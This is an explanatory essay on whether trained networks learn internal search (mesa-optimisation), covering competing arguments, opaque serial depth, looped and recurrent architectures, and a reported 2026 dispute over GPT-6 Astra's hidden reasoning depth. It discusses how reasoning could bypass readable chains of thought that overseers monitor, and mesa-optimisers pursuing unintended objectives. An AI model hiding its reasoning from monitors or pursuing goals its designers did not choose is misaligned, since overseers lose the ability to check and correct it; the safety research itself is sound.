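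ReAPO would probably still save computation if we counted arithmetic operations instead of responses. A chain of two equally long answers requires twice as many comparisons between tokens as two separate answers. Using 1.7 times fewer responses would still reduce total computation unless those comparisons made up more than about 70% of the computation for a separate answer. If the saving in responses were small, or the chains contained many long attempts, the extra comparisons could make chains require more computation overall.

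The kind of feedback matters at least as much. Reviewing its own work gives a model more computation, which helps if its reasoning was incomplete, but no new facts about whether the answer is right. A failed test or a reliable verdict provides such facts. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, this kind of feedback removed the disadvantage of revision for two of three models. The disadvantage remained for the third, which shows that a model must also be able to use the feedback.

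Neither feedback nor training removes the limits set by a task's structure. Varied independent attempts are hard to beat when a problem has few steps and its solution is easy to check. But if a problem has many steps and each depends on the one before, short chains may have almost no chance of finishing, and choosing among them cannot help. Once a single chain is long enough to succeed fairly often, it may be worth using the rest of the compute budget to run more chains.

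## The argument from efficient search to learned planners

In the experiments so far, either a programmer designed the search or a language model carried it out in readable text. A network might also learn to search inside its forward passes without anyone intending it to. One reason to expect this is that feedback lets sequential search use less compute, but that efficiency doesn't by itself show that training will produce networks that search.

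### Defining a mesa-optimiser by its internal structure

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for network parameters that reduce the loss. If it produces a network that is also an optimiser, that network is a *mesa-optimiser*, and gradient descent is the *base optimiser*. The term "mesa-optimiser" describes the kind of algorithm the network runs, not a separate agent inside it.

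Behaviour alone does not make something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it, not the cap, compared different ways of doing so. Similarly, training gives an image classifier a low error rate, but the classifier does not generally search for anything when it labels a picture.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger explained that the definition relies on internal structure because two networks can give the same answers throughout training, even if one searches and the other follows rules of thumb, and may then behave very differently in new situations. The same is true of networks with different objectives. For example, a network might learn to solve small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, it might go to the exit or to the arrow. Nobody can tell which from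 its training results, because the two were always in the same place. AI safety researchers worry that a mesa-optimiser could be very good at pursuing an objective that its designers did not choose.

Most learned planners that compare several plans would be mesa-optimisers, but the two categories are not identical. A network that works out a single sequence of moves and follows it without considering any others would be a planner but not a mesa-optimiser. A network that tries several formulas on some data and keeps the one that fits best would be a mesa-optimiser, though it plans no actions.

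An *amortised policy* is a learned mapping from situations to actions that gives good answers without comparing alternatives at run time. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, explains that such a policy takes a lot of computation to learn but little to use. Suppose training takes a million units of computation and each decision then takes one, while a search needs no training but takes 100 units per decision. After about 10,000 decisions, the policy will have used less computation in total. But the policy may fail in situations unlike its training examples, where a search could still find an answer.

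### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski divides optimisation into two kinds. A *selection* process tries options, gets a score for each and outputs one at the end, like a program that tests thousands of bridge designs in simulation. A *control* process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile can't fly several routes and keep the best, so it uses its sensors to correct its course as it flies.

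Selection and control can each contain the other. A chess program is a controller during a real game because it cannot take back its moves, but it chooses each move by selecting among many possibilities. A search program has to decide which option to test next, and it can't recover the computation used on a bad choice. Demski regards this decision as a form of control. Kiefer's method for the dial therefore combines the two, using control to decide where to take the next reading.

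The definition of a mesa-optimiser covers selection but not pure control, and Demski is not sure whether it should. A plant has no explicit goal and compares no plans, but it achieves complicated results in a changing environment, and a powerful artificial controller might do harm without any internal search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), John Wentworth distinguishes instead between searching within a model of the world and searching in the world itself.

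Four examples show how the definitions apply:

| System | What it does when it runs | Mesa-optimiser? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Compares the temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off | No |
| A* program | Compares partial routes by their cost so far and estimated remaining cost | No, because a person wrote it |
| Network that takes five internal steps of gradient descent | Improves one candidate answer five times | Yes, if it learned to do this and represents the objective |
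| Chess network without a search program | Turns a position into a move in one forward pass | Its play alone cannot settle this |

A thermostat has an explicit goal but does not search for ways to reach it. A* does search, so a network that learned to run A* would be a mesa-optimiser.

The third case is a matter of degree. Suppose a network has to find a number between 0 and about a million. A learned rule of thumb gives a first guess that is at most 32 away. Each step of gradient descent then halves the error, leaving at most 1 after five steps. The rule of thumb narrows the range by a factor of about 16,000, and the five steps narrow it by a further factor of 32. These steps are a sequential search, but most of the narrowing happens before they begin.

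In the fourth case, a transformer learned to play chess by imitating the judgements of a search-based program (Ruoss and colleagues, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that this transformer reached grandmaster-level strength without search, meaning that no program outside the network explored a tree of moves. The network might still compare moves within its layers.

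In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a straightforward network trained by reinforcement learning to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The later network learned by imitation, so it is not an exact test. Its strong play is consistent with their suggestion if the network searches internally, but is evidence against it if the network relies only on rules of thumb. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which it does.

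### The argument and what it requires

The argument from efficient search can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. On some tasks, a network makes better decisions if it compares options at run time.
2. Comparing options takes less computation if earlier results guide later comparisons.
3. The network's architecture can carry out enough dependent steps to do this.
4. Training can find a network that searches in this way, and prefers it to networks that do not.
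5. Training on these tasks is therefore likely to produce networks that search internally.

The first premise requires tasks where the best action depends on details that training could not cover. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a few simple rules give perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a network can play it well without searching. In chess and Go, most games soon reach positions the player has never seen.

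The network also needs its own evaluator. A chess program can use the rules of the game to work out exactly which position follows a move. A network has to learn to predict what each option would lead to and how good the result would be. If these predictions are poor, comparing more options may just lead the network to pick one it overestimates, as happens in best-of-N with an inaccurate scorer.

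The second premise holds when each result helps determine where to look next, as with the dial, but not for a combination lock. The premise is also about total work. A network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of arithmetic in each, so saving arithmetic does not give it more layers.

For the third premise, the number of dependent steps depends on how many layers the network has and whether it can pass information from one forward pass to the next, for example by writing text.

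The fourth premise contains two claims, that training can find a searching network and that it will favour one over the alternatives. To find one, gradient descent must make small changes that mostly improve performance. This could be difficult, because an internal evaluator may be useless until the network can also generate options and act on the scores. For training to favour a searching network, the network must perform better than the alternatives, or the training method must favour it for another reason, such as simplicity.

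### Cheap search can still lose to a rule

None of the comparisons between sequential and parallel search shows that searching takes less compute than not searching. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stick wins. There are 223,317 possible sequences of moves. A program that works upwards from the smallest pile and stores each result needs to evaluate only 21 pile sizes. But the first player can win without comparing any moves by always leaving a multiple of four sticks.

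Sequential search can therefore use thousands of times less compute than parallel search and still use more than a learned rule. The argument also requires that no rule the network could learn would do as well with the same compute. Efficient search makes this more likely, because a rule would then have to match search using the compute of 21 evaluations instead of 223,317. How good the available rules are still depends on the task.

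### The compression argument

An older argument for mesa-optimisation, from Hubinger and colleagues, depends on how simple search is to describe, not on how much compute it uses. They observe that training methods tend to favour simple solutions. A good policy for a complicated task may take a lot of information to describe, but a search procedure can describe it briefly by specifying how to find each action instead of listing them all.

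Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. If it has 100,000 two-way junctions and the correct turns follow no pattern, storing the route takes 100,000 bits, or 12,500 bytes. A program that can solve any maze fits in a few hundred bytes. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it might produce the general program even if it uses only one maze. They see chess and Go as similar cases, because tree search guided by rules of thumb is a single strategy that works across a huge number of positions.

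In the AXRP interview, Hubinger gave two reasons to expect learned search: it is a relatively simple procedure, and it works well in new situations. The second reason could matter even if training did not favour short descriptions. A network that memorised one maze would fail in the next, so training on many mazes would favour a network that could find its way through all of them.

The shortest search program rarely uses the least computation. For example, a very short program can sort a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. With 10 different items, this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, and with 20, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Efficient search needs extra instructions to store results and use them to choose the next step. The compression argument and the argument from efficient search therefore favour different algorithms when both description length and computation are limited.

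### Vendrov's objection

Ivan Vendrov used the example of random sorting in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), which criticises the compression argument. Vendrov suggests that programmers like explicit search because its code is short, and their time usually costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a computation with limits of, say, at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results, so that it gives the best approximate answer.

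Every network with this architecture has the same number of parameters and does the same amount of arithmetic, whatever algorithm it learns. A short search procedure therefore does not make the network smaller, and it uses computation and memory that could have gone into better rules of thumb. Vendrov concludes that gradient descent is much less likely to produce search than many people believe, and may instead produce a diffuse collection of rules of thumb.

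The limit on serial steps also limits the benefit of feedback. Suppose evaluating one option takes 10 serial steps with a million operations in each. A search that evaluated one option at a time could consider only five options in 50 steps, and would leave 99% of the arithmetic unused. A search that used the network's full width could evaluate 100 options in each of five rounds, though each option would have only about 1,000 bytes of memory. A few rounds with many options in each would therefore suit this network better than the sequential search that does the least total work, and the results for slot machines show that a few rounds can sometimes capture most of the benefit of feedback.

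*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out another difficulty for transformers. Each layer has its own parameters, and information cannot return to an earlier layer during a forward pass. A network that uses an evaluator in five successive rounds must therefore learn five copies of it in different layers. This makes the search procedure less compact, which weakens the compression argument.

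Vendrov and the commenters on the essay also disagreed about what kind of simplicity gradient descent favours. One commenter argued that simple behaviours correspond to more of the possible parameter settings, so training that starts from a random setting is more likely to find them. Vendrov replied that gradient descent favours functions that are small in a certain mathematical sense, which need not have short descriptions. A large table of random numbers between 0 and 0.01, for example, contains only small values, but no description of it is shorter than the full list. If Vendrov is right, search gains little advantage in training from having a short description.

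Vendrov allows exceptions. The objection applies to selection, so gradient descent might still produce a controller, including one that pursues goals through several levels of feedback. Search may also appear in tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. If no shortcut exists, there are few or no alternatives to search, so even a weak preference for simplicity could be decisive.

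The last exception covers training methods that limit how much information can go into the learned system. Evolution had such a limit, because a human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to list every connection in a brain. Vendrov thinks this may have favoured compact, general procedures in humans. Gradient descent currently has no such limit, because it sets each parameter directly, but future methods might, for example if many computers trained a network together over slow connections.

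### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth argued in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) that if a network contains a general search process, researchers with good enough tools could find it and give it a different goal. In the comments, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that networks would contain one, for much the same reason as Vendrov. A network that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work of planning is choosing which plans to consider.

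The mathematics of best-of-N supports this point. If plan quality follows a bell curve, the best of a million plans is on average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. A method of proposing plans that raised the mean by five standard deviations would, on average, do slightly better with a single plan.

Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be treating all search as brute force. Efficient search programs use rules of thumb to skip most options, and some ways of producing these rules are very general. One is *relaxation*, which removes some of a problem's constraints and uses the solution to the easier problem as a guide. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit. The straight-line distance that A* uses for road routes comes from ignoring the need to stay on roads.

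Such a guide depends on the environment but not on the goal. Straight-line distance helps find a route to any town on the map, so a network does not need a separate rule of thumb for each destination. Wentworth expects general search in trained networks to combine methods for producing such guides with fixed knowledge about the environment.

Wentworth also argues that search is often recursive. Suppose a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, which gives 10²⁰ possible sequences. If the planner can identify three intermediate goals that divide the plan into four equal parts, each part has 100,000 possible sequences, for a total of 400,000. The same procedure can search for each part if it accepts any goal as an input. Even a network with one final goal could therefore benefit from a search procedure that works for many goals.

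Wentworth offers human work as an example. One colleague's tasks included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas, and no one could have learned a separate rule for each such job. But Wentworth also thinks that most people act from habit most of the time and make little use of this general ability.

Shah accepted that a trained network could plausibly have this recursive structure, and that the objection about efficiency did not clearly apply to it. Shah still expected networks to be closely adapted to their training tasks, with search in a smaller role. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, whose rules of thumb are useful only for winning. Much of that knowledge would be useless if the goal were to maximise its number of pawns instead. This is a good reason to doubt that a learned search could easily be given a new goal, but a weaker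 reason to doubt that a network would search at all, because Stockfish relies heavily on search.

### What counts as search

Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov defines it as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, so a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. A* is a clear example because it may evaluate millions on realistic problems. People solving hard problems may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies, so Vendrov calls their reasoning "not very search-like".

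Wentworth defines a search process as one that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan or answer that scores well. By this definition, human problem-solving counts as search because it is so general, even when a person considers few candidates. Gradient descent also counts, because it works for a very wide range of objectives. Vendrov is reluctant to call it search when a network takes only five gradient descent steps, if most of the work went into setting up the starting point and the measure of error.

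*Gauss-Jordan elimination*, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations, combines the equations until the answer can be read off, without testing any candidate answers. Vendrov finds it strange to call this search, but argues that Wentworth's definition would include it. Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods that work for only a small number of problems. This leaves open how broad a class of problems a method must solve to count as search, since linear equations arise in many fields.

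The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence. Researchers using Vendrov's definition should look inside networks for several candidates and their scores, while those using Wentworth's should look for a component that produces different plans when given different goals. NicholasKees and janus warn that the first approach could miss a network that searches among constraints instead of complete solutions. A chess network, for example, might look for threats that any good plan has to deal with. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers this kind of search if the network scores the possibilities against an explicit objective, but the search would be hard to recognise.

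### When comparing options is worth the computation

Vendrov's objection seriously weakens the compression argument for a single forward pass, but it does not show that rules of thumb always make better use of computation. They could use it better on some tasks and worse on others, as Vendrov acknowledges by making an exception for random mazes.

Wentworth's reply shows that rules of thumb and search can work together, so evidence that a network relies heavily on rules of thumb does not rule out search. The reply does not show that gradient descent can find a general search procedure, or that such a procedure fits in the available layers. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* predicts that advanced AI will be a hybrid that relies mainly on amortised policies. Programs such as AlphaGo already combine amortised policies with search by design.

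The objection is also weaker when a language model writes a chain of thought, because the model can use the same layers thousands of times on a single question. It therefore needs only one copy of a repeated procedure and can spend more computation on harder questions. Part of the search may also appear in the text, where people can read it.

Suppose a network can use its computation either to produce one careful proposal or to produce and score ten quick ones. If the quality of quick proposals follows a bell curve and the network scores them perfectly, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Search is worthwhile if quick proposals are, on average, less than 1.5 standard deviations worse than the careful one. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, this limit falls to 0.8 standard deviations.

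Suppose the network has enough layers for two rounds of five, and the second round starts from the winner of the first. If the gains add up, as they did for the paper planes, the limits rise to 2.3 with perfect scores and 1.2 with the less accurate ones. Feedback therefore makes search worthwhile on more tasks for the same computation. A better rule of thumb can make the careful proposal harder to beat, but it may improve the quick proposals just as much.

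## How many dependent steps an architecture allows

How many rounds of internal search a network can run depends mainly on its architecture. An ordinary transformer can do an enormous amount of arithmetic in one forward pass, but most of it happens in parallel.

### Why a wider transformer has no more steps

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms each token's hidden state separately. Each layer can start only after the one below it has finished.

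At layer 30, a token can use what layer 29 computed for earlier tokens, but nothing from layer 30 or above can return to layer 1. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes such results as frozen at their depth, because later tokens can use them only in higher layers. A 60-layer network can therefore do at most 60 layers of dependent work per forward pass. Wider layers do more at once but hardly increase the number of dependent steps.

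Complexity theorists describe this limit using *threshold gates*, which take any number of inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if at least a set number of them are 1. A few layers of these gates can add up or multiply long lists of numbers. A circuit of threshold gates can therefore reproduce a transformer that stores its numbers with limited precision, and the circuit's depth does not grow with the length of the text. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such *constant-depth threshold circuits* can solve with a practical number of gates.

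Suppose a text lists the moves in a shuffle of five cups, and the task is to say where each cup ends up. Computer scientists widely believe that TC⁰ circuits cannot do this for lists of every length. They assume that these circuits are weaker than circuits of two-input gates whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹). If so, any network with a fixed number of layers fails at some list length, even if its width grows as a fixed power of that length.

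That length may be too great to matter in practice. Two successive moves amount to one rearrangement of the cups, so a network could combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A million moves would take only 20 rounds, and 60 layers might be enough for that. Inherently serial problems such as Rule 110 seem to have no such shortcut.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that some planning problems, such as finding the best plan when actions have uncertain outcomes, also belong to this harder group. They infer that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass, but the theory gives no exact number of layers at which planning becomes possible. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes the AI safety researcher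 Geoffrey Irving, who consulted experts on circuits. They told him that a depth limit is informative only if it is very low, and he considers a limit in the hundreds meaningless.

### How writing adds steps

A language model can get past the limit by writing a chain of thought, because each token it writes enters the bottom layer of the next forward pass. If the model writes down the order of the cups after every move, a longer list of moves only requires more text. Similarly, it could evaluate a logic circuit by writing the output of one gate at a time. With enough text, a transformer can therefore in principle solve inherently serial problems.

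A 60-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can run up to 600,000 layer computations in sequence. But the sequence passes through a token that people can read each time it returns to the bottom layer. A search of thousands of steps would therefore have to leave intermediate results in the text, though the text might not describe them clearly.

### Opaque serial depth

*Opaque serial depth* measures how much dependent computation a model can do between readable points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it as follows:

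1. Write the whole computation as a circuit in which each gate performs a simple operation on at most two numbers.
2. Mark the points that people can interpret, such as the tokens the model reads and writes.
3. Find the longest path that runs from one marked point to another without passing through a third.
4. Choose the circuit for which this longest path is shortest, among all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function.

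The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which could replace almost any long calculation. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so published figures are upper bounds on the minimum depth.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, November 2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, sets rules for which points count as readable. Tokens count only if the model learned them by imitating material that people can understand. Developers must not add tokens that lack a meaning people can understand, or train the model to use ordinary tokens as a code for hidden states. If later training happens to make the reasoning unintelligible, the tokens still count as readable, so that developers can work out the depth before training begins.

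For a standard transformer with L layers, width d (the length of each hidden state) and a context of S tokens, they give the approximation

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. The logarithms come from sums. Each layer contains several matrix multiplications, which add up about d products at a time, and attention adds up contributions from as many as S tokens. By adding in pairs, a circuit needs only log₂ d steps to sum d numbers.

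With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the width raises it to 5,400, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 10,320.

The calculated depth also depends on what a single gate can do, so depths are comparable only if they use the same definition of a gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 because they let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can combine several operations.

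According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. They do not know the depth of closed models, but would be surprised if any had more than twice that. In open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active per token. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to double only every three to four years.

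Most of this depth comes from adding numbers, so it greatly exceeds the number of search steps. Suppose each search step takes six layers, in which the network proposes options, scores them and uses the scores to choose what to consider next. The 60-layer network could then take ten steps, with many options in each. Even a depth of 17,000 would allow only about 33. The six-layer figure is illustrative, but even at three layers per step, the 60-layer network would be limited to 20 steps.

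Ten rounds are more than enough to find the best slot machine efficiently, but pointer chasing through 100 filing cabinets in ten rounds would require opening nearly every drawer.

### Architectures with longer hidden chains

Other architectures let information return to a layer without passing through text. For a network with 60 layers that processes 10,000 tokens, the longest hidden chains would be roughly as follows:

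| Architecture | Layers in the longest hidden chain | Steps of search, at six layers each |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 | 10 |
| Transformer looped 4 times | 240 | 40 |
| Transformer looped 32 times | 1,920 | 320 |
| Recurrent network | 10,060 | 1,700 |
| Network that feeds its final hidden state back | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 600,000 | 100,000 |

A *recurrent network* updates a hidden state at each token and carries it forward to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that a chain of computation can move up to the next layer or along to the next token, but never down, so its length is about the number of layers plus the number of tokens. Most of a long chain therefore consists of the same layer acting repeatedly, and that layer would have to carry out every part of a search step. Some networks of this general type have learned to plan in simple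 games.

Some networks that carry a state forward gain less depth than this. In Mamba, a recurrent language model, the updates are simple enough to combine in pairs, like the moves of the cups. This lets Mamba process a text in parallel, but it also limits how many truly dependent steps the model can take, so Sheffield and colleagues count its depth as only moderately greater than a transformer's.

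A *looped transformer* runs each token through the same layers several times before it produces an output. Each loop takes about as much arithmetic as adding the same number of separate layers, but it adds no parameters. The network can also use the same evaluator in every loop, which removes the difficulty that NicholasKees and janus raised for ordinary transformers.

Geiping and colleagues built a looped transformer called Huginn in 2025. It has two layers at the start, two at the end and four in the middle that repeat. During training, the middle layers ran 32 times on average, and the finished model could use 64 loops. That makes 260 layers, enough for 43 steps of search at six layers each. Some later models have used fewer loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* lists four loops for Ouro and two for Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters.

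A model that runs few loops per token can still have a long hidden chain. A transformer stores results from earlier tokens so that later ones can use them. Geiping and colleagues describe a version of Huginn that saves memory by letting different loops share this storage. If the third loop overwrites what the first loop stored, the first loop at the next token reads the third loop's result. Information can then pass through the loops again at every token, so the hidden chain grows in proportion to the length of the text, as Sheffield and colleagues point out.

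Some models reason in hidden states instead of written text. In COCONUT, a method from researchers at Meta, the final hidden state of one forward pass becomes the input to the next, with no token in between. A thousand such steps multiply the opaque serial depth by a thousand.

The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues still writes a token at each step, but feeds that token, combined with the final hidden state, into the next pass. The hidden state can carry much more information than the token. Gemma 3 1B, for example, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token carries at most 18 bits. Its final hidden state has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits.

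Wang and colleagues emphasise that this feedback does not lengthen the total chain of computation, because an ordinary transformer already reuses all its layers for every token it writes. With the feedback, however, the chain no longer has to pass through the text, so a search could continue in the hidden states while the model wrote about something else.

Long hidden chains make training harder. An ordinary transformer can train on every token of a text at once, because each layer needs only results from lower layers. If each token needs the final hidden state of the one before, the network has to process the tokens in order, which is slower. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this delay by running the whole text through the network up to three times. In each pass after the first, every token receives the hidden state that the token before it had in the previous pass.

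With the method, models with a billion parameters matched or came close to ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the method by also feeding back the outputs of individual layers. So far, there is evidence that this kind of feedback improves predictions, but not that the models use it to search.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used looping, or *recurrent depth*. This alarmed safety researchers, because companies rely on written reasoning to check what their models are doing. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* that several researchers were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

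OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The statement neither confirms nor rules out looping, because running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 layers once. If it covers every hidden path, though, it rules out a chain that grows with the length of the answer.

Pachocki did not say whether the figure referred to one token or to a whole answer, which would matter if Astra's loops shared storage. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, raised the possibility that OpenAI may have set the number of loops low for now and could easily increase it. That depends on whether Astra would perform better with more loops, which outsiders cannot test.

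The depth of GPT-4 is not public either. Sheffield and colleagues think that the OpenAI models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not give the number of layers or loops in its account of training. Kahn reported that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

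### What Astra can solve without writing

*Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) measured what models can solve when they have to answer immediately, using tasks with known or estimated completion times for people. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured in human completion time, at which it succeeds half the time. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a time horizon of 3 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under one minute to about an hour.

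*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes the same tests on Astra. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, which left too few failures for a reliable estimate. A direct calculation from the short-answer tasks gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. They concluded the horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

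The UK AI Security Institute put Astra's horizon on mathematics at 30 minutes, longer than an earlier trend would have predicted. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and found that horizons were doubling every nine months. At that rate, the best models would have reached about 7 minutes by September 2026. Differences between the sets of problems may account for part of the gap.

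Astra's improvement over GPT-5.5 varied greatly between tasks. The percentages of correct answers included:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Tower of London, a puzzle about planning moves | 37 | 70 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle similar to Sudoku | 3 | 15 |

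The gains in chess and the Tower of London might come from better internal planning, but better rules of thumb could also produce them. Performance on Sudoku improved only slightly, even though a search that can undo its mistakes helps with hard Sudokus, so whatever Astra does within its layers is not a reliable general search.

These results are consistent with Pachocki's statement. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reports that results from open models suggest a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. If that held generally, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long, turning GPT-5.5's 3 minutes into roughly 19. But deeper models usually differ in other ways, and repeating the same layers may help less than adding new ones. This consistency therefore shows only that a moderate increase in depth could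 explain Astra's results.

Extra parallel computation can also improve answers. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each competition mathematics question raised Astra's score by about 12 percentage points. In an ordinary transformer, such filler lets the network compute at more positions but adds no layers. A longer time horizon therefore doesn't directly measure how many dependent steps a network takes.

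### Whether networks use the depth they have

A network may not use all the dependent steps its architecture allows. The count of allowed steps can even include some that could not contribute to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, is unusually deep for an open model because each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that these procedures add 12,200 to its depth. They regard the high total as a flaw in their measure, because each procedure works on so few numbers and has no learned parameters.

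In looped transformers, the benefit of extra steps depends on the task. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn's performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to everyday descriptions, largely levelled off after about eight loops, while its performance on school mathematics and programming problems kept improving with more. This is some evidence that a network can use extra steps when a problem needs them, but not that it uses them to compare options.

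The full-bandwidth transformer tests this more directly. When the whole text goes through the network k times, information can pass through the feedback connection at most k − 1 times. When the model writes one token at a time, information could pass through it thousands of times. Yet Wang and colleagues found that on this text, passes after the third hardly changed the hidden states or the accuracy of the predictions, so a chain of three forward passes gave almost the same result as a much longer one.

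The training method may be partly responsible. With three passes, training can adjust how a hidden state affects the next two tokens through feedback, but not how it supports a search hundreds of tokens long. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) uses at most two passes per training update, which covers only one token of feedback. A model trained on problems that reward long hidden calculations might learn to use much more of the available chain.

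## Which training setups reward internal search

A network that has room for many dependent steps will learn to search with them only if training rewards the results. Hubinger and colleagues proposed several conditions that affect how likely this is. They argued from theory and did not test the conditions by experiment:

| Training setup | Effect on search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | Favours it | A search can find an answer for a case that training never covered |
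| More work left to run time | Favours it | Training has not already prepared a good rule for each case |
| Wide range of learnable algorithms | Favours it | Training can find a search procedure only if the network can represent one |
| Pressure towards simple solutions | Favours it | A search procedure can be shorter than a list of the answers it finds |
| Penalty on running time | Disfavours it | Rules prepared in advance give faster answers |
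| Memory that lasts between steps | Favours it | The network can store partial results and continue from them |
| Built-in search program | Disfavours it | The program already supplies much of the benefit |

Training a network to predict people may also encourage search. People often compare options, so a network that models their choices may learn machinery for comparing options that it can reuse in making its own choices. This could apply to language models, which learn mostly from human writing.

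A network's size has opposing effects on whether training favors internal search. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the blog version of the argument, uses the term "algorithmic range" for the variety of algorithms that training could find. A larger network can represent more kinds of search, but it also has more room to store separate rules, which makes a compact procedure less necessary.

### Why variety favours search

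Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the effect of variety with a simple model that measures optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining options, so choosing one move out of 32 takes five bits.

Training supplies P bits in total, and the network faces N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Teaching the network to do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of the training. The rest goes into tuning its rules, divided equally among the N situations. Each situation therefore gets

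(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of optimisation, and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this total largest. If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², the results are:

| Kinds of situation | Bits from tuned rules | Bits from search | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are 10 kinds of situation, but it raises the total tenfold when there are 1,000, because the network has to learn how to search only once and can then do it in every kind of situation, while each tuned rule helps in only one.

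The model overestimates the effect if rules carry over from one situation to another. Two chess positions may look different and still require the same manoeuvre. N should therefore count only the situations that need different rules, which may be far fewer than the situations a network encounters. The amount of search is also limited by how much computation the network can do at run time.

### Stored skill or search

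The same tradeoff applies to the total computation a task requires. Suppose learning a rule of thumb takes 10⁹ units of computation, using it takes almost none, and searching takes 10³ units per case. After about a million cases, learning the rule will have taken less computation than searching each time.

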